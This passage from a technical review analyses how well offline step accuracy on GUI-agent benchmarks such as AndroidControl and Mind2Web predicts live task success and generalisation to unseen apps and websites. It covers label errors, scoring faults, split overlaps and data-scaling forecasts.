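Zeng and colleagues found that agents did better in live tests, where they could act freely, than in offline tests, where they had to match every recorded step. On tasks in Chinese apps, UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded 29.3% of the time offline and 38.9% live, while UItron-72B succeeded 47.4% of the time offline and 54.1% live. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' freedom to explore and correct errors in live tests.

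The two tests differed. The live test kept only 86 of the 109 tasks because of login problems, and it used GPT-4o to judge whether the agent had finished. UItron's live scores come from a version with additional reinforcement learning, so UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the cleaner comparison. Its result suggests that on tasks of about five steps, an agent's ability to take alternative routes and recover from mistakes can outweigh compounding errors. Compounding errors could matter more on longer tasks.

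Yang and colleagues combine these influences in one inequality:

*J* ≥ 1 − *H* · *C* · (1 − *M* − *η*).

Here *J* is the probability of completing a task live, *H* is the maximum number of steps, *M* is the step accuracy on recorded screens, and *η* is the average probability that the agent chooses a valid action other than the recorded one. *C* measures how far the screens the agent visits differ from the recorded ones. It is the largest ratio, across all screens, of how often the agent visits a screen to how often that screen appears in the recordings.

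Two agents with the same step accuracy can have very different guaranteed completion rates. With five steps, *M* = 0.90, *η* = 0.08 and *C* = 1, the agent completes at least 90% of tasks. That minimum falls to 50% if *η* is 0 instead, and to 70% if *C* is 3 instead.

The inequality is less useful for predicting a particular agent's success. Testers rarely know *η* or *C*, and with a step accuracy of 71% the guarantee is near or below zero unless *η* is large. The proof also assumes that the agent never reaches a screen absent from the recordings, which is unrealistic after a mistake.

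Yang and colleagues compared scores at intermediate points in the training of their 3B and 7B models. The correlation between step accuracy on AndroidControl and task success on AndroidWorld was 0.76. It was 0.89 for training runs with a penalty that kept the model close to its starting version, and 0.63 for runs without the penalty. Step accuracy is therefore a fairly good guide to progress within one training method, provided the model stays close to its starting version.

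Single-step scores predict task completion less reliably when comparing different kinds of systems. On a corrected set of 398 AndroidControl steps, GUI-Libra-3B scored 57.3%, and GPT-4o with a separate grounding model scored 57.0%. But on AndroidWorld, GUI-Libra-3B completed 25.2% of tasks, while the GPT-4o system completed 42.6%.

The web results show a similar mismatch. GUI-Libra-4B got 50.0% of steps right on recorded websites, compared with 40.1% for GPT-4.1 with a grounding model. But on Online-Mind2Web, where agents work on live websites, the GPT-4.1 system completed 29.7% of tasks and GUI-Libra-4B completed 25.7%.

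These live figures average the verdicts of two AI judges, which often disagree. For GUI-Libra-8B, o4-mini accepted 19.3% of the runs and WebJudge-7B accepted 36.7%. The model ranks above GPT-5 with a grounding model under one judge and below it under the other.

### Wrong labels

Some recorded actions are wrong. Yang and colleagues put the error rate in AndroidControl's action types and coordinates at roughly 20%. Leung and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is flawed, also counting unclear instructions and steps with several valid actions. Elsewhere they give shares for three kinds of flaw that add up to about 70%, but those shares may refer only to the steps they had already picked out as suspicious.

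Correcting these flaws raised the scores of their five models by a further 3.1 to 6.2 points. However, they looked for flaws only in cases that three strong models had all failed, so they missed any wrong labels that one of those three happened to match.

Wrong labels also affect the generalisation gap. Suppose a share *e* of the labels is wrong in both the in-domain and the unseen split, and no prediction ever matches a wrong label. Then

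observed accuracy = (1 − *e*) · true accuracy,

and the gap shrinks by the same factor. If *e* is 0.2, an observed gap of 12 points means a true gap of 12 / 0.8 = 15 points. Observed accuracies of 71% and 59% would correspond to true accuracies of 88.75% and 73.75%. The effect on estimated task success is much larger. Over five independent steps, the agent would complete 55% of tasks in familiar apps and 22% in unfamiliar ones, instead of 18% and 7%.

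The assumptions behind this correction are doubtful. UItron-72B scores 92.4% on AndroidControl with high-level instructions, which would be impossible if 20% of those labels were wrong and no prediction matched them. Either that test set has fewer errors, or the matching rule accepts some correct actions despite wrong labels, or the model has learned to reproduce the errors. A model that has learned the annotators' mistakes in particular apps would gain more on the in-domain split, making the observed gap too large.

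If one test split has more wrong labels than another, an agent can score differently on the two even when its true accuracy is the same. For example, an agent with a true accuracy of 80% on both would score 68% on the split with 15% wrong labels and 60% on the one with 25%. Researchers should check a sample of labels from each split before correcting the gap between splits for label errors.

### Many steps from few apps

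Suppose an unseen-app test has 3,475 steps from 64 apps, and an agent gets 59% of them right. If the steps were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.6 points either way. But steps from the same app share menus, icons and layouts, so an agent that misreads one menu will probably fail each time that menu appears.

The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of steps per app, here about 54, and *ρ* is the correlation between steps in the same app. If *ρ* is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the margin grows to about 4.1 points. The test is then worth about 550 independent steps. Recording more tasks in the same 64 apps would help little, while adding new apps would help a lot. If a few apps supply most of the steps, the margin is wider still.

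A gap of 12 points would probably remain after this correction, but a gap of three points might not. Comparing two agents on the same test is easier, since a difficult app usually lowers both scores. The tester can calculate the difference between the agents' scores in each app and see how much the average difference changes after leaving out some apps or counting them twice.

### Errors in live scoring

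The programs and judges that score live runs make mistakes too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* re-examined 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had completed the task in 10.7% of the runs, and the task was impossible or the environment was broken in 4.7%.

The rate ranged from none of 24 runs on WorkArena to five of 23 on WebArena. People and AI models also disagreed about what counted as an error. Two AI models and two groups of people all reviewed the same 104 runs, and their estimates ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

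That audit covered only failures. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual check of every run that OSWorld-Verified's scripts had passed, which found no false successes. The scripts did reject some valid work. In one task, an agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it. The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but rejected the agent's answer, "Mount Huashan.jpg".

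On phones, *ScopeAct* (2026) found that AndroidWorld's checker rejects valid results in five task templates. Two of them involve setting the screen to full brightness. The checker requires a stored value of 255, but the Settings app displays 100% from 249 up. Correcting the five templates changed between 0 and 12 of 348 results per agent, or up to 3.4 points. Some agents gained more than others, so the faulty checks could change a close ranking.

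These errors are a particular problem when comparing apps. Tran and colleagues wrote a separate checker for each app but report no audit of the checkers. If the checker for one unfamiliar app wrongly rejected a tenth of the completed tasks, a true success rate of 40% would appear as 36%, and the app would look harder than it is.

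## What AndroidControl measured as training data grew

Li and colleagues built AndroidControl to find out how much a GUI agent gains from more demonstrations, both in apps it has trained on and in apps it hasn't. In 2024 they fine-tuned PaLM 2S, a smaller version of a 2023 Google language model, on training sets of 5 to 13,604 episodes. They tested each fine-tuned model on an in-domain split and three unseen splits. The scores are low by current standards, but the experiment is still useful because it measured the generalisation gap at every training-set size, including one so small that almost everything was unfamiliar to the agent.

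### The splits and the experiment

Twenty paid annotators recorded the 15,283 demonstrations over the course of a year. They received short descriptions of app features in 40 categories, such as creating a note in a note-taking app, and turned each description into one or more tasks in apps of their own choice. Li and colleagues then divided the episodes as follows:

| Split | Episodes | Steps | Apps | App categories | Elements per screen |
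|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 13,604 | 74,722 | 769 | 39 | 222 |
| Validation | 137 | 690 | 99 | 29 | 214 |
| Test, in domain | 721 | 3,897 | 296 | 35 | 222 |
| Test, unseen apps | 631 | 3,475 | 64 | 12 | 185 |
| Test, unseen tasks | 803 | 4,464 | 90 | 12 | 182 |
| Test, unseen categories | 700 | 3,891 | 68 | 4 | 185 |

The AndroidControl paper doesn't define when two tasks count as the same. Most instructions in the in-domain split are also absent from the training data, so the unseen-task split must be based on something broader than the instruction, perhaps the feature description.

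The researchers used LoRA with rank 4 for training sets of fewer than 1,000 episodes, and tried both rank 4 and rank 64 for larger sets, starting at 1,000. They trained each model on high-level and low-level instructions together. In the low-level test, the agent received both the overall goal and the instruction for the current step. The researchers counted a click as correct if it fell within the target element's bounding box, and treated tapping an app's icon as equivalent to opening the app by name.

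### Accuracy from 5 to 13,604 episodes

The table gives accuracy on the in-domain split and the gaps to the three unseen splits, in percentage points. A negative gap means the agent did better on the unseen split.

| Episodes | Rank | High-level, in domain | Gap: apps / tasks / categories | Low-level, in domain | Gap: apps / tasks / categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 26.9% | 1.2 / 0.5 / 1.8 | 55.7% | −1.2 / −0.9 / −0.7 |
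| 10 | 4 | 30.6% | 0.7 / −0.5 / 0.4 | 56.4% | −1.9 / −1.8 / −1.8 |
| 100 | 4 | 43.3% | 0.9 / 0.8 / 1.2 | 58.6% | −4.1 / −3.1 / −3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 53.2% | 4.2 / 3.9 / 5.1 | 68.0% | 0.0 / 0.7 / 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 63.9% | 8.7 / 8.3 / 9.7 | 78.7% | 2.0 / 3.1 / 3.2 |
| 13,604 | 4 | 65.5% | 6.8 / 5.8 / 7.3 | 80.7% | 2.1 / 2.8 / 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 57.6% | 6.5 / 5.9 / 7.4 | 72.3% | 1.3 / 1.9 / 2.2 |
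| 10,000 | 64 | 69.6% | 11.9 / 12.7 / 10.7 | 81.9% | 5.6 / 6.1 / 6.7 |
| 13,604 | 64 | 70.8% | 12.3 / 11.2 / 13.4 | 83.2% | 4.7 / 5.9 / 6.4 |

One of these gaps differs from the published one. For 10,000 episodes at rank 4, Li and colleagues report a high-level gap of 7.7 points on unseen categories, but their accuracies of 63.9% and 54.2% are 9.7 points apart. They repeat the mistake in the text, where they give that model's high-level gaps as 7.7 to 8.7 points instead of 8.3 to 9.7.

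Trained on all the data with rank 64 and given high-level instructions, the agent got 70.8% of steps right in domain, 58.5% in unseen apps, 59.6% on unseen tasks and 57.4% in unseen categories. With low-level instructions, it got 83.2% right in domain, 78.5% in unseen apps, 77.3% on unseen tasks and 76.8% in unseen categories. The agent made 42% more errors in unseen apps than in domain with high-level instructions, and 28% more with low-level ones.

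Fine-tuning helped on unseen material too. Between the first and last rows, high-level accuracy rose by 43.9 points in domain and by 32 to 33 points on the unseen splits, so about three quarters of the improvement carried over. The gap is the improvement that didn't carry over, not an ability the model lost in training. Later gains carried over less well. From 1,000 episodes to all of them, at rank 64, the agent improved by 13.2 points in domain but by only 7.2 to 7.9 on the unseen splits.

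The gap between in-domain and unseen accuracy depended heavily on the LoRA rank. On the full training set, raising the rank from 4 to 64 increased high-level accuracy by 5.3 points in domain but lowered it by 0.2 points on unseen apps, 0.1 on unseen tasks and 0.8 on unseen categories. Almost half of the final 12.3-point gap on unseen apps therefore came with the higher rank. The extra capacity may have stored details of particular training apps. With only 1,000 training episodes, the same change helped on every split, adding 4.4 points in domain and 2.1 to 2.4 on the unseen splits.

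How the researchers chose the final models may have widened the gap. They picked the version of each model that did best on the validation split. The training split has 769 of the dataset's 833 apps and the unseen-app split has the other 64, so no app appears only in the validation split. A version that did slightly worse in familiar apps and better in unfamiliar ones would not have been chosen.

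Li and colleagues report no error bars and apparently trained each model once. In *GUI-JEPA*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent on AndroidControl three times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of its high-level accuracy was 0.8 to 1.0 points on each split. If PaLM 2S varied as much, a gap of 12 points is far too large to be noise, but a difference of a point or two between the unseen splits could be.

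### From the gap to distribution shift

Distribution shift is the natural explanation for the gap after training, because the in-domain split shares its apps and kinds of task with the training data and the unseen splits do not. The low-data rows are evidence against the other explanation, that the unseen splits are simply harder. Five training episodes covered a handful of apps at most, so nearly all of the 296 apps in the in-domain split were as unfamiliar to the model as the 64 in the unseen-app split, and its high-level accuracy was almost the same on both. The gap then grew with the training set, while the test episodes, the scoring and the starting model stayed the same. The rank also changed, but with rank held at 4, the gap on unseen apps still grew from 1.2 to 6.8 points.

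Subtracting the early gap gives a rough correction for difficulty:

corrected gap = gap after full training − gap after five episodes.

For high-level instructions, this leaves 11.1 points in unseen apps, 10.7 on unseen tasks and 11.6 in unseen categories. Starting from the 100-episode row instead gives similar figures (11.4, 10.4 and 12.2). For low-level instructions, the correction depends more on the starting row, giving 5.9, 6.8 and 7.1 points from the five-episode row but 8.8, 9.0 and 9.6 from the 100-episode row.

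The negative low-level gaps suggest that the unseen splits were at first slightly easier. Their screens have about 17% fewer elements, which leaves fewer wrong ones to choose from. According to Li and colleagues, a few apps with extremely crowded screens raise the average in the other splits, and the small set of held-out apps happened to include too few of them. The effect on difficulty may be modest, since the agent saw a filtered list of usually fewer than 50 elements.

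The correction also assumes that a weak model's score reflects how hard a split is, which can fail because of a floor effect. Suppose a quarter of the steps in each split are easy enough for a beginner. Another 50% of the in-domain steps and 38% of the unseen ones are moderately difficult, and the rest are very hard. A beginner that completes only the easy steps scores 25% on both splits, while a competent agent that also completes the moderate ones scores 75% in-domain and 63% on the unseen split. This 12-point gap would come entirely from difficulty, but subtracting the beginner's gap of zero would not remove any of it.

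The mix of apps could produce a similar effect. On a sample of 500 test steps, the fully trained model got 82.5% of high-level steps right in Google's own apps and 58.7% in other developers' apps, and the in-domain split may contain more of Google's apps. After training on five episodes, the difference between the two groups was already 12.6 points. At that stage, the share of steps in Google's apps would have to be about 10 percentage points higher in domain to explain the whole 1.2-point gap between in-domain and unseen apps. The same difference in share would explain roughly 2.3 of the 12.3 points after full training. This estimate is rough because the percentages for Google's apps appear to come from only 103 steps.

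A better test of whether the unseen splits are harder uses a capable agent not trained on AndroidControl. In *AppVLM*, Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues (2025) ran several such agents on all four splits with high-level instructions. M3A, which prompts the model GPT-4o twice per step, got 60.8% of steps right in domain, 60.4% in unseen apps, 59.3% on unseen tasks and 60.8% in unseen categories. Llama-3, fine-tuned on AndroidControl, got 65.5% in domain but only 57.1% to 58.7% on the unseen splits. M3A was less than five points behind Llama-3 in domain, so a floor effect can't easily explain why M3A had almost no gap. This is good evidence that most of the gap on high-level instructions comes from what the fine-tuned agents were trained on, not from harder test material.

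The same can't be said with confidence about low-level instructions. In *T2T Technical Report*, Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on steps extracted from public video tutorials, without any AndroidControl data. The model's in-domain low-level accuracy rose from 73.3% to 83.0%, and its gaps grew from between 1.5 and 2.3 points to 4.8 in unseen apps, 5.1 on unseen tasks and 6.1 in unseen categories. PaLM 2S had gaps of 4.7, 5.9 and 6.4 points at nearly the same in-domain accuracy, so a low-level gap of this size can appear without training on AndroidControl episodes.

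The tutorials may have covered many of the popular apps in the in-domain split. Alternatively, the mix of actions may differ between the splits. Accuracy on scroll steps rose from 19.1% to 64.6%, or about 550 more correct steps, compared with a net gain of about 610 across all actions. If the in-domain split has more scrolling, learning to scroll would widen the gap even if the apps were equally familiar. Xie and colleagues don't break down the actions by split, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

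### Three unseen splits with mostly the same episodes

The test set has 1,543 episodes, of which 721 are in the in-domain split. The three unseen splits have 631, 803 and 700 episodes but draw on only about 822, so most of those 822 must belong to more than one unseen split. Li and colleagues allowed the overlap because separate splits would have left less data for training.

Wang and colleagues checked the released file that assigns episodes to splits. The three unseen splits contain 827 different episodes, five of which are also in the in-domain split. Every episode from an unseen category is also in the unseen-task split. The unseen-app split shares 606 episodes with the unseen-category split and 607 with the unseen-task split. From these overlaps it is possible to work out how many episodes have each combination of labels:

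| Labels on the episode | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Unseen app, task and category | 606 |
| Unseen task and category | 94 |
| Unseen task only | 102 |
| Unseen app only | 24 |
| Unseen app and task | 1 |

Nearly three quarters of the episodes carry all three labels, so the three gaps are calculated largely from the same episodes. Their similarity is not evidence that new apps, new tasks and new categories are equally difficult. Only 24 episodes have a new app without a new task, which is too few to isolate the effect of the app.

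The labels are also inconsistent. The unseen-app split should contain the whole unseen-category split, but the category split is larger, and 94 of its 700 episodes have no unseen-app label. The table of splits shows the same problem. The dataset has 833 apps, of which 769 occur in training, so at most 64 can be unseen. The unseen-category split has 68 apps, so at least four of them must occur in the training data. Likewise, the 39 training categories and four unseen ones should total 43, but the annotators worked from 40.

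Episodes that use more than one app could explain part of this. In one example from the dataset, the annotator shares a book from a reading app through Gmail. Gmail might then count among the apps of an unseen category even though it is familiar from training. Whatever the reason, the "unseen" categories included some familiar material, which would tend to make the measured gap too small.

The overlaps do allow a rough estimate for new tasks in familiar apps. The unseen-task split contains the whole unseen-category split plus 103 further episodes, and only one of these has an unseen app. The two splits differ by 573 steps. PaLM 2S got 59.6% of 4,464 steps right on one and 57.4% of 3,891 on the other, so its accuracy on the additional steps was about

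(0.596 × 4,464 − 0.574 × 3,891) / 573 ≈ 75%.

This is slightly above its in-domain accuracy of 70.8%. The same calculation gives about 71% for AppVLM-base, the AndroidControl version of Papoudakis and colleagues' model, compared with 73.9% in domain. New tasks alone seem to have had little effect on these two agents' accuracy, so most of the gap would come from new apps and categories.

The estimate could be off by several points. Rounding errors in the published percentages grow about eightfold in the subtraction, and Li and colleagues merged some steps before scoring, so their exact counts differ from those in the formula. It is also unclear how hard the 103 episodes are, because PaLM 2S already did better on them than in domain after five training episodes (about 35% against 26.9%), while M3A did worse (about 49% against 60.8%). A direct test would need many more episodes with new tasks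 in known apps.

This calculation also points to a probable mistake in the published results for 10,000 episodes at rank 64. The printed accuracies, 56.9% on unseen tasks and 58.9% in unseen categories, would imply only about 43% on the additional steps, compared with 62% after 1,000 episodes and 75% after all of them. Swapping the two accuracies would give about 72%, which fits the trend. This model's in-domain scores are also suspicious because they are 69.6% and 81.9% on both the full split and the in-domain part of the 500-step sample, whereas every other fine-tuned model scores differently on the two. The gaps for this row are therefore uncertain, although swapping the two unseen accuracies would not change their average.

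### How many demonstrations would be enough

Li and colleagues used their results to predict how much data a reliable agent would need. They found that accuracy rose roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of episodes, *n*:

accuracy = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*n*).

Here *b* is the gain from ten times as much data. Extending the lines gave these estimates:

| Target | Episodes needed, in domain | Episodes needed, unseen splits |
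|---|---|---|
| 95% of low-level steps | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 95% of high-level steps | 1 million | 60 million |
| 99% of high-level steps | 2 million | 150 million |

A model that met the 99% target for step accuracy would complete about 95% of five-step tasks if errors were independent. The fully trained model got every step right in only 21.3% of the five-step test episodes and 7.6% of the six-step ones.

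A least-squares line through the published in-domain scores has a slope *b* of 12.9. On that line, getting 95% of high-level steps right would take about 920,000 training episodes, and 99% would take 1.9 million, close to the original estimates. For the average of the three unseen splits, *b* is 9.4, and the same targets would take about 77 million and 206 million episodes, somewhat more than the published figures but of the same order of magnitude.

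The paper gives conflicting figures for the number of training episodes needed to reach 95% in-domain accuracy on low-level instructions, with 500,000 in the main text and 1 million in the conclusion. The line through the published scores reaches 95% at about 470,000 episodes, so 500,000 is probably correct.

A larger problem is that the high-level results on the unseen splits don't follow a straight line. The table gives the gain from each tenfold increase in data, with the higher rank from 1,000 episodes up:

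| Increase in training episodes | Gain in domain | Average gain on unseen splits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 12.7 points | 11.9 points |
| 100 to 1,000 | 14.3 points | 8.7 points |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 12.0 points | 6.8 points |

As training data grows, successive gains stay about the same in domain but shrink on the unseen splits. The published fit has an *R*² of 0.986, where 1 would be perfect, but a straight line can fit six points on a gentle curve that well too. The line gives the early, steeper gains as much weight as the later ones, so it is likely to overestimate performance on new apps.

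If every further tenfold increase in training data added 6.8 points, as the last one did, the agent would need nearly 3 billion episodes to reach 95% on the unseen splits and about 10 billion to reach 99%. If the gains kept shrinking, it would need even more. The same method gives 1.3 million and 2.8 million episodes in domain, so the in-domain forecast hardly depends on which part of the curve it is based on.

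The estimate of 3 billion is not reliable either. It is based on the difference between two models, each apparently trained only once. At rank 4, the average on the unseen splits rose from 48.8% with 1,000 episodes to 58.9% with all 13,604. If that trend continued, reaching 95% would take about 160 million episodes. Reasonable choices thus give estimates from 60 million to 3 billion episodes, and even the lowest is more than 4,000 times the largest training set measured.

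Wrong labels in AndroidControl may also keep measured accuracy below 95%, however much an agent trains. The curve would then level off because of the label errors, and the number of demonstrations needed for 95% *true* accuracy would remain unknown.

It is also unclear what kind of demonstrations the forecast refers to. Li and colleagues drew each training set at random from the same pool, so a larger set contained both more apps and more episodes per app. Sixty million more episodes in the same 769 apps would probably help less in a new app than the same number spread over many thousands of apps. Li and colleagues never varied the number of apps separately, so we can't distinguish these cases from their results.

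Despite these doubts, human demonstrations of this kind were not going to make PaLM 2S dependable in unfamiliar apps. The lowest estimate for unseen apps is 60 million episodes, almost 4,000 times the size of AndroidControl, which took 20 people a year to collect. This conclusion may not hold for models that start with much better general abilities, or for training methods other than imitation.

### Later models on the same splits

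Li and colleagues fine-tuned only one model but expected others to follow the same pattern. The few later results that keep the splits separate mostly agree, though the size of the gap varies:

| Model | Instructions | In domain | Gap: apps / tasks / categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2S, fine-tuned | High-level | 70.8% | 12.3 / 11.2 / 13.4 |
| Llama-3, fine-tuned | High-level | 65.5% | 8.4 / 6.8 / 7.2 |
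| AppVLM-base | High-level | 73.9% | 8.5 / 8.0 / 8.8 |
| GUI-JEPA | High-level | 60.1% | 15.6 / 13.3 / 14.9 |
| GPT-4o with M3A, prompted | High-level | 60.8% | 0.4 / 1.5 / 0.0 |
| PaLM 2S, fine-tuned | Low-level | 83.2% | 4.7 / 5.9 / 6.4 |
| GUI-JEPA | Low-level | 83.1% | 10.7 / 9.9 / 10.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no further training | Low-level | 73.3% | 1.8 / 1.5 / 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on video tutorials | Low-level | 83.0% | 4.8 / 5.1 / 6.1 |

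The scoring rules differ between papers, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap clearly depends on more than the dataset. AppVLM-base beat PaLM 2S in domain and had a smaller gap on all three unseen splits. It is a 3-billion-parameter model that receives the screenshot with numbered boxes around the elements, whereas PaLM 2S received only text. Papoudakis and colleagues didn't test which difference between the two systems was responsible.

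GUI-JEPA has an unusually large gap, perhaps partly because of how it chooses actions. It lists the possible actions on the screen, scores them all and takes the best, instead of writing out an action as text. Its options for opening an app include only names from the training data, so it will usually fail to open an app absent from training. In the low-level test by Xie and colleagues, opening an app made up 608 of 7,846 steps, or nearly 8%. GUI-JEPA's low-level gap in unseen apps is six points larger than PaLM 2S's, and failing most of these steps could account for the difference. Letting the agent read the app's name from the instruction would fix this problem, and is much simpler than teaching it how new apps work.

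In *Beyond Syntax*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with a method that also rewards actions with the same effect as the recorded one. Wizwand lists the published scores in *Step success rate on AndroidControl (IDD)* and *Step success rate on AndroidControl (Cat-Unseen)*. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 67.4% in domain and 59.7% in unseen categories. The new method raised these to 69.4% and 61.2%, but the gap between them widened from 7.7 to 8.2 points.

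The gap can also shrink while accuracy falls on every split. After fine-tuning AppVLM on AndroidControl, Papoudakis and colleagues ran it in the live AndroidWorld apps and trained it on its successful attempts. Its accuracy on AndroidControl fell by 4.9 points in domain and 3.2 points on each unseen split, which reduced the gap in unseen apps from 8.5 to 6.8 points. Yet its success rate on 82 live AndroidWorld tasks rose from 11.4% to 37.8%. Accuracy on AndroidControl fell partly because the dataset's annotators usually recorded a "wait" after opening an app, an action AppVLM stopped producing after training in AndroidWorld, where the software pauses automatically. The live tasks came from the same apps as this additional training, so the rise is little evidence of how AppVLM performs in unfamiliar ones.

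Most recent papers don't report the splits separately. Wang and colleagues compare ten AndroidControl scores for models that work from screenshots. Six have no stated split, and the other four combine all the splits. Papers now also use the dataset for different purposes. Yu and colleagues use it as an in-distribution test, while *SE-GA* (2026) describes its AndroidControl test as out-of-domain.

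Zeng and colleagues set aside 1,000 episodes as an out-of-domain test, as an earlier project did. The official unseen splits contain only 827 different episodes, so at least 173 of the 1,000 must come from elsewhere in the dataset, where the apps and tasks also occur in the official training split. Scores on this test therefore can't be compared with PaLM 2S's 58.5% in unseen apps.

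## Held-out websites, apps and devices in other recorded datasets

The 12-point gap on AndroidControl comes from a single collection of phone tasks, in which the unseen splits share most of their episodes. Fine-tuned agents also lose accuracy on websites, tasks and devices held out in other datasets. But prompted models often do worse on that held-out material too, so the loss can't all be due to fine-tuning.

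### New websites and new domains in Mind2Web

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 recorded tasks on 137 real websites. The team picked three to five popular US websites in each of 31 domains, which they grouped under travel, shopping, entertainment, service and information. Paid annotators proposed and demonstrated the tasks, such as finding a restaurant in Boston that offers pickup at 5 pm.

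The dataset has three test sets. The cross-task set, which is the in-domain split, has new tasks on websites from the training data. The cross-website set has new websites from familiar domains, and the cross-domain set covers all the service and information websites. The last three columns are for Multimodal-Mind2Web, a cleaned version with screenshots.

| Split | Tasks | Websites | Tasks after cleaning | Actions per task | Elements per page |
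|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,009 | 73 | 1,009 | 7.7 | 602 |
| Cross-task | 252 | 69 | 177 | 7.6 | 607 |
| Cross-website | 177 | 10 | 142 | 7.2 | 612 |
| Cross-domain | 912 | 54 | 694 | 5.9 | 494 |

Deng and colleagues report 73 cross-domain websites. Adding the 73 training websites would make 146, more than the dataset contains, so the table lists 54, the number left after subtracting the other splits' websites from the total.

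Their agent, MindAct, uses two models, both fine-tuned on the training split. The smaller one ranks the elements on the page and keeps the top 50, and a language model then chooses among these in groups of five. A step counts as correct if the agent picks an acceptable element and performs the right operation on it, with the right text or option. Every task counts equally, however many steps it has.

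With Flan-T5-XL as the language model, MindAct got 52.0% of steps right on the cross-task set, 38.9% on new websites and 39.6% in new domains. The last two scores are 13.1 and 12.4 points below the cross-task score. When the researchers repeated the test five times with the elements grouped differently, these gaps averaged 12.4 and 12.3 points. The XL version scored higher than the smallest version of Flan-T5 on every split, but the smallest version had smaller gaps, at 11.5 and 9.4 points.

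As on AndroidControl, most of the benefit of fine-tuning carried over to new websites and domains. Before fine-tuning, Flan-T5-XL chose correctly about 11% of the time on the cross-task set, 8% on new websites and 12% in new domains. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on new websites by about three quarters as much as on the cross-task set, and in new domains by a little over two thirds as much.

The ranking model accounts for little of the gap. It kept the right element among its 50 candidates in 88.9% of cross-task steps and 85.3% of cross-website steps. If Flan-T5-XL chose equally well in both settings whenever the right element was available, this difference would lower its score on new websites by only about two points.

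The in-domain score may be too high, which would overstate the gap. *AdaptAgent* (2024) reports that the cross-task set overlaps substantially with the training tasks. It therefore compared all the tasks on each website by Jaccard similarity (the material two tasks share divided by all the material in either) and rebuilt the test set from the tasks least similar to any other.

Surprisingly, websites in new domains were no harder for the agent than new websites in domains it had trained on. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies mainly in how each website is designed and how its controls behave. Tasks in different domains share many operations, and the language model may already be able to break a goal into steps. On a library's website, for example, an agent has to search, filter a list and fill in forms, much as it did on travel websites.

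Another possible reason is that the cross-domain test is easier. Its tasks are shorter than those in the cross-website test, and its pages have about a fifth fewer elements. This could hide an additional performance loss from the new domain. Results from models not trained on Mind2Web can help reveal such a loss.

### Prompted models on the same web tests

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuned and prompted models on Multimodal-Mind2Web. GPT-4V was OpenAI's first GPT-4 model that could read images. The table gives step accuracy on the cross-task set and how much it differs on the other two sets.

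| Model | Cross-task | Gap: new websites | Gap: new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 53.5% | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| BLIP-2-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 47.0% | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4V, prompted | 40.2% | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Gemini Pro Vision, prompted | 19.6% | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| CogAgent, prompted | 17.6% | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 (text only), prompted, 30 tasks per set | 32.3% | 5.3 | 2.6 |

On AndroidControl, prompted GPT-4o had almost no gap, which suggested that fine-tuning was the main cause. Here, however, GPT-4V did noticeably worse on new websites, so those ten websites are probably harder for any model.

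We can use GPT-4V's drops in accuracy to estimate roughly how much of Flan-T5-XL's gap comes from difficulty. One method subtracts GPT-4V's gap in points from Flan-T5-XL's. The other assumes that difficulty lowers both models' in-domain accuracy by the same proportion. By these estimates, fine-tuning accounts for 2 to 5 of the 12.4 points on new websites and 10 to 11 of the 14.6 points in new domains.

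All the prompted models in the table scored 2 to 4 points higher on the cross-domain set than on the cross-website set, which suggests that the cross-domain items are easier. The fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL still scored 2 points lower on the cross-domain set. New domains therefore seem to have reduced its accuracy more than new websites did, though the easier items partly concealed the difference. This weakens the claim that a new domain reduces accuracy no more than a new website does. However, one result suggests that the cross-domain items are not easier. When Deng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 on 50 tasks from each set, it got 30.1% of steps right on new websites and only 26.4% in new domains.

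The comparison has several weaknesses. The GPT-4V agent chose from elements selected by the ranking model, which was trained on Mind2Web. The ranking model's lower recall on new websites could explain about two points of GPT-4V's 7.8-point gap. CogAgent picks a point on the screenshot without using the ranking model and still had a gap of 4.2 points, but it got fewer than one step in five right.

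The samples are also small. If the share of correct steps varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (an illustrative value), the 95% margin of error on GPT-4V's gap would be about 6.6 points for new websites and 5 points for new domains. The true margin for new websites is larger because there are only ten of them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the 137 websites were in GPT-4V's training data.

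In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked people to identify the element that GPT-4V had described in words. On 30 tasks per set, this raised the model's step accuracy from 39.1% to 61.9% on the cross-task set and from 32.7% to 65.0% on new websites, so the gap disappeared. The model apparently described the right action on unfamiliar websites about as often as on the others, and lost points when it had to match its description to an element. With so few tasks, the margin of error on a difference between two sets is around 15 points, so this result is only suggestive.

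Flan-T5-XL's lead on the cross-task set may also overstate its skill. Zheng and colleagues ran 90 tasks from the three sets on live websites. Flan-T5-XL completed 8.9% of them, text-only GPT-4 completed 13.3%, and the GPT-4V agent completed 37.8%, although text-only GPT-4 had been far behind Flan-T5-XL on recorded steps. Fine-tuning may have taught Flan-T5-XL which of several valid routes the annotators preferred on the training websites. That would raise its in-domain score and widen the gap without making it more useful.

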